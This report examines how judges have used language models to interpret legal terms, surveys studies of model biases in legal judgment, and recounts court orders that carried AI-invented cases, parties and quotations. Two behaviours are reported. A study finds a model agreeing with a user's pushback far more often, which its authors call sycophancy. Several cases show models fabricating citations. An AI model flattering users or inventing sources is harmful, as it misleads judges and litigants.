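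Newsom wrote a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result, to explain how he had thought about the word "landscaping." Dictionaries did not settle whether landscaping has to involve natural features or serve an aesthetic purpose. When he looked at photographs of the trampoline, he felt that it wasn't landscaping, but he couldn't say why and did not want to decide on instinct. He wondered aloud how ChatGPT would define the word, and a clerk asked it for the ordinary meaning.

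ChatGPT's definition of "landscaping" covered both aesthetic and practical changes to land, and its examples included paths and fences. This matched Newsom's sense of how people use the word. He did not want to accept the definition just because he agreed with it, so he and his clerk asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT's answer was that it can be, and Bard's was more equivocal. Newsom took the answers to mean that the work "just might be landscaping", which went against his reaction to the photographs.

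The court ruled for the insurer on a different ground. Under Alabama law, an insurance application is part of the policy, and Snell had stated in his application that his work did not include building recreational or playground equipment. Newsom joined the court's opinion in full. Even a good chatbot definition of "landscaping" would not have led anyone to the application, though the parties had also concentrated on that word.

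Newsom returned to the subject in September 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*. The Eleventh Circuit (2024) had to decide whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him, which would justify a longer sentence. Newsom agreed that precedent required the court to say yes, but thought the precedent was wrong. He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT and then Claude.

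He noticed that the models sometimes gave slightly different answers to the same question, which "initially spooked" him, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each. According to AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*, the answers shared a "common core". They consistently described physical restraint as the use of tangible force through bodily contact or a device, and pointing a gun involves neither.

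Judge Rosenbaum reached the same conclusion in the case without citing a chatbot. She combined dictionary definitions of the two words and examined the sentencing guideline's examples (tying, binding and locking up a victim). She also compared the approaches of ten other federal appeals courts, five of which require more than a pointed gun. Newsom got a definition from the chatbots, but a court that wanted to overturn the precedent would also have to address the guideline's examples and the other courts' rulings.

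### Newsom's reasons for using language models

Newsom argues that language models learn from huge amounts of ordinary writing, take context into account and are available to everyone. They can also interpret phrases that dictionaries omit, and a judge can publish the questions and answers for others to check, as he did. He acknowledges that the models can hallucinate, that they miss speech that people never put online, and that lawyers or litigants might try to manipulate them.

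Judge Kevin Newsom's claims for large language models are fairly modest. Greenberg Traurig's *Sequel Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024) notes that he endorses the models as a complement to other methods, not a replacement. Policyholder Pulse's *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty* quotes his view that they are imperfect but that "it would be myopic to ignore them".

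He also came to see the variation between the models' answers as a strength. Millions of Americans asked what "physically restrained" means would use different words but broadly agree, and he thinks the models' answers reflect this.

The comparison with a survey is questionable, because ten answers from one model are ten draws from the same set of probabilities, not the views of ten people. How much the answers vary also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. Lowering the temperature makes the answers more alike but adds no evidence about how Americans speak.

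### What a chat window hides

Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue that chatbot design encourages this kind of mistake. A chat window shows one answer from one model. Comparing 30 answers means opening 30 conversations and copying out the results, so most people won't do it. In March 2025, they asked two models Newsom's trampoline question ten times each, using software that displays many answers together.

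| Is installing an in-ground trampoline landscaping? | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8 | 0 |
| Leaning yes | 2 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Leaning no | 0 | 10 |
| No | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were each consistent, but they contradicted each other. This is a serious problem for a test that Newsom proposed in *Deleon*, where he reasoned that consistent answers give us more confidence that a model has found the correct meaning. By that test, we should have more confidence in both models, although they cannot both be right.

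Google replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the court issued *Snell*. Newsom mentioned the change but did not report asking the newer model. We can't infer from the 2025 results what Gemini would have answered then, but they show how quickly an answer in a published opinion can go out of date.

Newsom's method gives more consistent answers when the question asks only what a phrase generally means. He had already written in *Snell* that asking directly about the trampoline "might have been a mistake". When Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman repeated his *Deleon* experiment, which asked for a general meaning, all 30 answers contained a similar definition. They found the same core definition when they increased the number of answers to 100. Models may therefore be more reliable on what a phrase generally means than on whether it covers a disputed case. Two examples can't establish that,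 and courts usually have to decide the disputed case.

Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman also suspect that judges will turn to AI mainly when a legal question is hard. They compare this to George Priest and Benjamin Klein's theory that close disputes are more likely to reach judgment because the parties tend to settle the others. Newsom turned to ChatGPT only after dictionaries had not settled his question. If that is typical, judges will consult AI when its answer can do the most damage, because no other source points firmly the other way.

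This is plausible but untested. The main support is a laboratory study in which people planning a trip were more likely to consult AI when they felt uncertain. Judges in Pakistan also used their assistant for much routine work, such as editing.

Better software might show where models disagree without making judges more sceptical. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite an experiment in which consistent but wrong answers led people to doubt their own correct beliefs, so 30 matching answers could be more misleading than one. They helped develop some of the software they recommend and report no test of it with judges.

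Other judges have taken up Newsom's idea. In *Ross v. United States*, a 2025 case in the District of Columbia, a dissenting opinion included answers from ChatGPT and cited Newsom's *Snell* concurrence. A colleague responded with concerns about security, privacy, reliability and bias. In August 2026, *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026), published in Colorado Lawyer, examined the still-open question of whether courts can use language models to interpret insurance policies.

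### Consulting AI before or after deciding

In both cases, Newsom worried about seizing on an answer because it matched what he already thought, so he asked a further question or tried another model. That helps only if the second answer is likely to differ when the first is wrong, and models trained on much of the same text may share the same mistakes.

In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel writes that AI tends to build an argument for whatever conclusion a question hints at. This is useful to a lawyer, who has a side to defend, but a judge who consults AI before reading the record and hearing the arguments may stop thinking critically too soon. Schlegel advises judges to start with issues where they already know the answer, so that they learn where the tool struggles. His warning is an opinion, but it fits the experiments in which people judged less accurately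 after first seeing a wrong AI answer.

Brandon Waldon and colleagues suggest asking a model for the strongest arguments on both sides, which would at least remove the hint from the question. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman doubt that this is enough, because the judge would still see only one version of each argument and could anchor on it.

Using AI only after the decision creates a different problem. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman describe a 2024 study by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided the outcome and then asked a language model to justify it. Liu and Li argue that judges can easily overlook errors in these justifications because they always support the decision already made. In Yan's experiment, judging first helped people resist a misleading recommendation. But the Shenzhen judges had no competing recommendation to resist, and their early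 decision gave them a strong reason to approve the text.

In a focus group covered by Scottish Legal News' *New research explores judicial attitudes to AI*, a senior UK judge worried about judges "becoming de-skilled and pressing buttons". One skill at risk is testing a decision by writing out the reasons for it. A judge who struggles to justify an outcome may realise that it is wrong and change it. A language model can usually produce a fluent justification for either outcome, so a judge who leaves the writing to it may not notice when the outcome is wrong.

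## The tendencies a judge takes over from the model

A judge who adopts a language model's answer also adopts the tendencies behind it, such as preferring strict rules or giving more weight to whatever comes last. If many judges use the same model, they may all adopt the same tendencies.

Suppose 100 trial judges face the same unsettled question of law, and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. If they decide independently, about ten will be wrong, and their rulings will conflict with the others' rulings, which alerts lawyers and appeal courts to the problem. If all 100 instead adopt the answer of one model that also has a 10% chance of being wrong, the average number of wrong rulings is still ten, but there is a 90% chance that none are wrong and a 10% chance that all are. In that second case, the rulings agree and the mistake looks like settled law.

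Appeals also become less useful. If three appellate judges each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three use the same model as the trial judge and adopt the same answer, the appeal won't correct any error in it.

Real courts lie between these extremes. Judges share textbooks and precedents, so their errors are never fully independent, and a model may answer differently when judges word their questions differently. Uniform answers also treat like cases alike, which is an advantage if the answers are right.

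Several research teams have measured tendencies in AI models that judges might adopt. The newest models they tested are GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so none of their results covers a current model.

### Kansas law or Nebraska law

The legal scholar Eric Posner and Shivam Saran have repeated two experiments on American judges, with language models in place of the judges. The later study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a case that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given to 61 federal judges.

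A woman suffers serious injuries in a car that her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The accident happened in one of these states, and both people lived in the other. The judge sits in a third state, whose own law determines which of the two to apply:

- Wyoming has a rule, which is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened.
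- South Dakota has a looser standard, which is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived.

They also varied which party was more sympathetic, which made no significant difference to the judges or to any of the models.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
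| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges and GPT-4.1 had almost the same score but made very different errors. The judges departed from the expected answer in 3 of 13 Wyoming decisions and 26 of 48 South Dakota decisions. GPT-4.1 was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming, apparently because it always chose the state where both people lived. If every judge in Wyoming had relied on GPT-4.1, they would all have decided this case wrongly for the same reason.

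The judges' 52% probably makes them look worse than they were, because they had 50 minutes and no clerks. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, because it lets a court weigh other connections to each state. Under Wyoming's clearer rule, 10 of the 13 judges gave the expected answer, and two of the other three invoked a public policy exception.

Still, many of the South Dakota departures were plain mistakes. In 14 of the 26, the judge looked at where the parties lived after the accident instead of where they lived when it happened. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions.

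### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran's earlier study, *Judge AI* (2026), used an appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges and later to 91 law students. Spamann and Klöhn had adapted it from a case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes by supporting the forces that committed them. The main issue on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his support towards the crimes.

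Spamann and Klöhn varied the defendant's attitude and the precedent. The defendant either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. Each participant received one of two real precedents, one supporting upholding the conviction and the other supporting reversing it. The precedent was persuasive but not binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it.

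GPT-4o decided the appeal 100 times. The percentages here follow from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

| Upheld the conviction | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent for upholding, sympathetic defendant | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Precedent for upholding, unsympathetic defendant | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Precedent for reversing, sympathetic defendant | 83% | 60% | 80% |
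| Precedent for reversing, unsympathetic defendant | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Sympathy influenced the judges but precedent did not, while the opposite was true of the students and GPT-4o. The 31 judges were spread over four versions of the case, so each figure in their column represents only about eight people. These small groups may explain the odd result that judges upheld the conviction more often when the precedent pointed towards reversal.

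Even when the precedent favoured reversal, GPT-4o upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time, compared with 60% for the students, so precedent alone doesn't explain its decisions either. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding, which GPT-4o may have learned because most appeals fail. An appeals judge who used such a model for a first opinion would start out slightly biased against every appellant.

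Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges:

- They asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted 17 or 18 votes for upholding the conviction in every version of the case.
- They told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. It often mentioned the defendant's remorse but treated it as irrelevant to guilt.
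- They told it to reason as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges should consider policy and justice as well as rules. It used policy arguments to defend the precedent and upheld the conviction every time.
- They asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. This produced a sympathy effect, which they count as a partial success. But as they describe it, GPT-4o became more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the reverse of what the judges did.

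They also reran the original task 14 times, on GPT-4o at other settings and on six other models. In 12 of the reruns, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges', and both exceptions were runs of GPT-4.1. But the newest model, Gemini 3 Pro, differed from the students by an average of 33 percentage points and from the judges by about 60, so it resembled neither group.

Some of the other models responded to sympathy, though not consistently. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues because it had to work from summaries of the longest documents, but by their own account the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

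### Is strictness a defect?

Lawyers call the models' approach formalism, the view that a judge should apply the legal rule and disregard everything else. Legal realists reply that judges also consider whether the result is just or sensible, and that this often improves the law.

The 2025 working paper version of Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* concluded that "Judge AI is a formalist judge, not a human judge". The published version calls GPT-4o competent but suggests that it may have done worse than the judges, because it decided like the students and few people believe that students are better judges than professionals. Judge Cynthia Norton of the federal bankruptcy court in western Missouri wrote that this argument "cracked us up".

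The argument is also weak, because resembling students in one respect does not make a model a bad judge. Students could be better than judges at following a precedent in a one-hour exercise and worse at almost everything else the job requires.

The war crimes appeal provides a better argument for formalism. The judges upheld the conviction of the unrepentant defendant 93% of the time and that of the repentant one 56% of the time, yet none of them mentioned sympathy in their reasons. A defendant cannot appeal against a reason that the judge leaves out. (Posner and Saran do note that a judge might treat remorse as evidence about what the defendant intended.)

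The car accident case is the best argument for realism. Judges applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, although the law as Klerman and Spamann read it required the cap in 46%. Posner and Saran think some judges were trying to avoid an unjust result, though the sample is too small to be sure. In 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as a violation of the right to a jury trial. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. If every judge had started from the answer of a model that always applied the cap when the rule required it, fewer might have questioned the rule's fairness. But judges who avoid a cap by quietly choosing the other state's law don't give their reasons, as a court does when it strikes a cap down.

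Strictness is most worrying when the law calls for judgment. The 48 judges who applied South Dakota's standard split 22 to 26. GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 100 of its decisions under that standard, so a judge who consulted it would have seen no sign that judges disagree on the question.

### How much the better advocate matters

Models that follow clear law consistently can still give inconsistent answers when the law is unclear. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) assume that a judge should be open to argument but should not simply side with the better advocate. They chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the US federal appeals courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court.

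Four models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The researchers then gave 20 AI judges (various models at different reasoning settings) the facts and one argument for each side, always from different advocates. Because chance decided which side an advocate argued, each would win about half the time if skill made no difference. The measure of persuadability is the distance from that even split:

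Persuadability = |wins for advocate A − wins for advocate B| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, persuadability is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. The scale runs from 0 to 0.5, where 0.5 means the same advocate always wins.

All 20 AI judges could be persuaded to some extent. The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairings, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the range was 63% to more than 90%. The researchers also reversed the order of the two sides in the GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o trials to see whether the result changed.

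| AI judge | Stronger advocate's wins in the most uneven pairing | Results that changed when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro for the order test) | 66–73% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68–73% | 14–17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73–79% | 16–18% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 90–91% | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63–67% | 58% |

(The ranges cover different reasoning settings and, for the wins, whether the advocates had seen the arguments from the real case.)

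GPT-5 nano looks the hardest to persuade, but only because it barely distinguished between the arguments. It changed its decision more than half the time when their order changed. A court that chose a model only for its low persuadability score might therefore choose one of the worst models.

Some of the apparent order effect may be ordinary variation between runs. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common answer about 92% of the time at the higher reasoning setting. At that rate, two runs of the same request would differ roughly 8% to 15% of the time, so the fact that 11% of its results changed with the order is no evidence that order matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer 97% of the time at its higher setting, so two runs would differ only 3% to 6% of the time. Changing the order changed 18% of its results, so order probably mattered for that model.

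Suttle and Lillis tested no human judges, so their experiment does not show that the models are more persuadable than people. Good lawyers presumably win more hard cases before human judges too. But the models do seem to respond to something that legally trained readers don't. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, and both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the AI judges did. Neither graduate rated GPT-4o's lowest, though the AI judges consistently found them the least persuasive. The graduates agreed on only 100 of the pairs, so their ratings are not a very reliable benchmark.

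A further test is closer to how a judge might use a chatbot. Each model decided a case without hearing any arguments, then saw an argument for the side it had ruled against. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 11% to 18% of trials when the argument came in a fresh request, but in 55% to 66% when it came as the user's reply to the model's first answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in at most 19% of trials either way. A judge who argues with a sycophantic model may get their own opinion back and mistake it for independent support.

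### The order of the evidence

The order in which facts are presented can also affect how a model assesses them. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10, in 720 trials each. The study compared these ratings with those of 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal background.

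In some trials, the model or person also gave an interim rating after the first passage.

| Mean final guilt rating | Innocence passage last | Guilt passage last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No interim rating** | | | |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| **With interim rating** | | | |
| People | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
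| GPT-5.2 | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

The same evidence had more influence when it came last. This effect was weaker in GPT-5.2 than in people, and much weaker than in GPT-4o. On this test, a judge who deferred to GPT-5.2 might be less affected by the order of the evidence than one who worked alone.

Asking for an interim rating increased the order effect in both models. It also raised GPT-4o's final ratings, by 0.70 points when the innocence passage came last and by 1.27 points when the guilt passage did. A clerk who uploads a file in stages and asks for an assessment after each stage could therefore get a different final answer than a clerk who uploads everything at once.

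Bessis and colleagues tried to reduce the order effect by telling the models to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify the rating. These instructions had limited and inconsistent effects across both models. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, but a clear effect remained under every instruction.

### Victims and prestigious names

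*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested two other biases in five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking). The first, the "virtuous victim" effect, is a tendency to consider people more moral because someone has harmed them. The second, the halo effect, is a tendency to let one impressive trait, such as a prestigious job, influence unrelated judgments.

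In one story, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The student behaves identically in both versions, but every model rated her character higher when the classmate broke the iPad. The increase ranged from 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.5 in an earlier study of people. A model with this tendency might rate a complainant as more credible because of the harm she alleges, when the court often has to decide whether that harm occurred.

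Prestige had mixed effects. In a discrimination case, the models awarded about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one, and the human benchmark was 3 times. For embezzlement, DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor about a year longer in prison than a receptionist. In the other models that answered, the two sentences differed by less than four months in either direction. An expert witness's university influenced the models less than it influenced people.

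These results are only rough indications. Liu averaged ten answers per question, some models refused to answer, and the human figures come from separate studies with different materials. Individual answers also varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards against companies ranged from $20 million to $325 million, so chance variation in a single answer could affect the parties more than the average bias.

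### What a reviewing judge could catch

A judge can catch an invented case by looking it up, but a slanted answer may contain no false statements. One of GPT-5's answers in the car accident experiment applied South Dakota's standard to a crash in Kansas and chose Nebraska law. It cited the relevant legal principles and two South Dakota decisions, and explained why a case cited by the defendant did not control the result. It acknowledged where the crash had happened but gave this little weight. A clerk could verify every citation without learning that 9 of the 25 judges who faced the same combination of states had chosen Kansas law.

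A slant can also be too small to see in any one case. When GPT-5.2 gave no interim rating, the order of the documents shifted its final rating by an average of 0.23 points on a ten-point scale, which was detectable only by comparing hundreds of ratings. A judge who receives a single rating of 5 can't tell whether it would have been 4 if the documents had been in a different order.

Judges could test an answer by submitting the briefs again in the opposite order, or by removing a party's name and occupation. If the answer changes, they know not to rely on it. A consistent answer may still be wrong, however. GPT-4.1, for example, was wrong every time it applied Wyoming's rule.

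## How invented facts and cases entered court orders

In the summer of 2025, lawyers found that rulings in their cases from two federal courts and a Georgia state court contained invented cases, quotations or facts. The courts had not caught these errors themselves, although invented cases are easy to look up.

### The Mississippi restraining order

Mississippi's House Bill 1193, passed in 2025, restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and several organisations sued to block it, arguing that it was too vague and violated their right to free speech. On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate, who has sat in the federal trial court in Mississippi since 1985, granted them a temporary restraining order, which briefly pauses a law until the judge can hold a fuller hearing.

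Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, lists the errors that an appeals court later found in the order:

- It named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, and two officials as defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles.
- It quoted four phrases from the law, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in it.
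- It stated, with no evidence in the record, that the law had already led three universities or colleges to cancel DEI programmes.
- It cited declarations (written statements given as evidence) from four people who do not appear in the record and may not exist.

Most of the invented material was plausible. According to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, the supposed plaintiffs included the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University, which might well have joined such a lawsuit. Two of the false quotations, "race or sex stereotyping" and "race or sex scapegoating", are terms from a 2020 executive order on diversity training. A language model without the text of the Mississippi law would tend to produce the usual vocabulary of such measures. We can only guess whether that happened here,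 but a reader who knew the subject and did not check the statute could have missed the error because the terms were familiar.

The Clarke County Tribune reported that lawyers on both sides noticed the errors. The state attorney general's office, which was defending the law, consulted the plaintiffs and filed a motion on 22 July asking Wingate to clarify or correct the order. The next day the court removed the order from the docket and posted a corrected version still dated 20 July.

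On 28 July the state asked the court to post the original alongside the new version so the appeals court would have a complete record. Wingate refused on 1 August. He attributed the problems to "clerical errors" and wrote that "No further explanation is warranted", according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*. Later that month he granted a preliminary injunction blocking the law until a final ruling.

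On 28 July, Vance and Bose (2025) reported in *AI ruling?* that the order also referred to cases that did not seem to exist. One of these, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, was still in the corrected version.

### Wingate's explanation

Wingate explained himself only after Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him on 6 October. Grassley asked whether AI had helped to prepare the order, who had reviewed it, and why the original had disappeared from the public record.

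Wingate (2025) replied on 21 October in a letter to the head of the federal courts' administrative office. He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search product, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. He said the clerk's early draft was docketed without his chambers' usual levels of review, which include a cite-checking tool. He explained that he had removed the original so that no one, including litigants without lawyers, would cite it. He said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, not errors in the core legal reasoning or the result.

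This account is incomplete. If the only mistake had been posting the wrong document, the corrected order should have been free of such errors, but it still contained an invented case. Either that order was also issued without the review, or the review missed the case. The letter does not mention *Cousins*, although reporters had questioned the order's citations almost three months earlier. It also does not state whether Wingate read the first draft before the court issued it.

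The errors may also have affected the legal reasoning. To grant a restraining order, a judge has to find, among other things, that the plaintiffs are likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that a later ruling could not repair. Cancelled programmes would be evidence of harm, and a law's exact words are central to deciding whether it is too vague.

Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently and staff to print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Staff following the printing rule would have caught *Cousins* because they would not have found it on Westlaw, but a reviewer can find the false plaintiffs and declarations only by comparing the draft with the docket.

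| Check | What went wrong | Who caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Did not confirm the AI-assisted draft against the complaint, the statute and the record | Lawyers on both sides, within two days |
| Judge | The order went out in his name without the usual review | Lawyers on both sides, within two days |
| Docketing | Chambers posted an early draft as the final order | Lawyers on both sides, within two days |
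| Correction | The new version kept an invented case and the old date | Reporters questioned the case in July 2025, and the appeals court confirmed in 2026 that it did not exist |
| Public record | The court removed the original order | The state, which attached a copy to a later motion |

The last row mattered because the original was no longer open to the public, and the appeals court called itself "lucky" that the state had filed a copy.

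### The Fifth Circuit takes the case away

The state appealed the injunction to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. On 21 August 2026 the court told the lawyers to prepare to argue whether another judge should take over, according to *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026). At the hearing ten days later, Judge Jerry Smith asked whether using false AI-generated information was a serious matter. Rob McDuff, who represented the plaintiffs, agreed that it was but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed the decision.

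On 22 October the panel vacated (cancelled) the injunction and told the district's chief judge to reassign the case. In the opinion, Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and accused Wingate of "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". He also faulted Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedent, so the AI errors were only part of the reason for the ruling. According to ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026), the hallucinations were in the July restraining order, while the panel vacated the August injunction. Wingate has acknowledged AI use only in the July order.

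Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined Smith's opinion. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only its final paragraph, which vacates the injunction, sends the case back and orders the reassignment. In a three-sentence concurrence, she added that teachers must remain free to teach students not to discriminate. All three judges agreed that Wingate should not keep the case, but only Smith and Engelhardt endorsed the criticism of his conduct.

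The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional, but it spent ten pages telling the next judge how to read it. It rejected the plaintiffs' fear that the law would ban classroom discussion of Martin Luther King or the Ku Klux Klan. It imposed no sanction. The plaintiffs had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, and one of their lawyers told the Associated Press that the law would take effect seven days after that deadline passed or the court denied the request. Some coverage had suggested that the state could enforce the law again at once.

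### Did the judge defer, or did he not read the draft?

McDuff's remark implies that Wingate decided to grant the order and then let an unread draft go out, though McDuff represented the side that wanted to keep the order. If so, Wingate did not defer to AI about the outcome. He relied on the clerk and on the review process. The clerk, however, does seem to have shown automation bias by treating Perplexity's account of the docket as accurate when the docket itself was available.

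The corrected order is harder to explain as a draft that nobody read, because by 23 July chambers knew that the text contained serious errors and someone had worked on it. The *Cousins* citation may have remained because staff fixed only the errors they had heard about, or because someone looked at it and trusted it. The public documents do not show which.

The difference affects the remedy. If Wingate had made up his own mind and only the text was wrong, he could have gone back to the record and written a proper order. If the false material helped persuade him, correcting the text would not be enough, because the material would already have shaped his view. That would be an argument for a new judge. In the experiments on judging before and after AI advice, a wrong rating often still affected people after it had left the screen. But no one can establish what Wingate would have decided with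 an accurate draft, and he may not know himself.

The Fifth Circuit could order reassignment without answering this question. It has used two tests in earlier cases. Under one, it considers whether the judge would have trouble setting aside views already expressed, whether a new judge would help preserve the appearance of justice, and whether the gain in fairness justifies the duplicated work. Under the other, it considers whether a reasonable person might doubt the judge's impartiality. The panel found that the case met both. Smith left open who had misapplied the law, writing that it was the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent".

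Appearance is a sensible basis for the decision, because an order the judge didn't read is no better for the losing party than one in which the judge deferred too much to AI. Either way, no judge has properly considered that party's arguments. But reassignment hurt the plaintiffs, who had done nothing wrong and had helped to report the errors. They now have to start again with a new judge and without an injunction.

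### An intern's research in New Jersey

Judge Julien Neals, of the federal trial court in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion on the same day that Wingate's court replaced its order. In the opinion, issued on 30 June 2025, he had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of CorMedix, a drug company. A lawyer for CorMedix then wrote to him that the opinion misstated the outcomes of three cases and attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them. By then, lawyers in another shareholder lawsuit had cited the opinion as authority.

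Grassley wrote to Neals as well. Neals replied in October 2025 that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and that the court had released the draft by mistake before he and his staff finished reviewing it. His chambers already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but he had told staff about the ban only orally and has since put it in writing.

These errors were harder to spot than *Cousins* because the cases were real. Printing them would have helped only if someone then read them.

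The two federal judges each said that a junior staff member had used AI and that a draft had been issued before review. If that is right, the usual review might have caught the errors. But the judges' own conduct was in question, and neither published the drafts or the exchanges with the AI product.

### A lawyer's proposed order in Georgia

In Georgia, the false cases seem to have come from outside the judge's chambers. American trial judges often ask the winning side to write a proposed order, which the judge can edit or sign as is. This saves the court time, but the winning side has an interest in making the ruling look well supported.

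In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia reviewed a trial court's refusal to reopen a divorce case, in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. Sufyan Esaam had notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, of the divorce case by publishing a notice, and the trial court granted the divorce in July 2022. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, later asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her (Akron Legal News, 2025).

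Shahid pointed this out on appeal. Her husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a brief that left the point unanswered and added 11 more citations that were invented or irrelevant. The appeals court noted that Lynch appeared to have prepared the trial court's order. It suspected generative AI but made no finding about how the false cases had got into the order. It vacated the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500.

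The judge who signed the order may never have used an AI product. Banning AI in chambers or training clerks to use it carefully would not have prevented the error. The only protection was to check the lawyer's citations before adopting them, which judges should have been doing long before ChatGPT. Neglecting that duty is riskier now because generative AI lets a careless lawyer submit convincing citations to authorities that do not exist.

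### A property dispute in India

In the Mississippi and Georgia cases, the appeals courts cancelled the rulings under appeal. Courts in India disagreed about whether a ruling should be cancelled because it relies on invented cases.

In August 2025, a junior civil judge in Vijayawada, Andhra Pradesh, rejected objections to a court-appointed surveyor's report in a property dispute. The judge's order cited four past judgments, and the losing party challenged it in the state's High Court, arguing that those judgments did not exist. Asked to explain, the judge told the High Court that they had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed the citations were genuine.

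The High Court accepted that the judgments were fake but let the order stand, reasoning that a false citation is not enough to overturn a result if the trial court applied the correct legal principles to the facts. The case then went to the Supreme Court of India as *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*. In February 2026 the Supreme Court declared that a decision based on non-existent judgments is misconduct and not just an error in decision-making.

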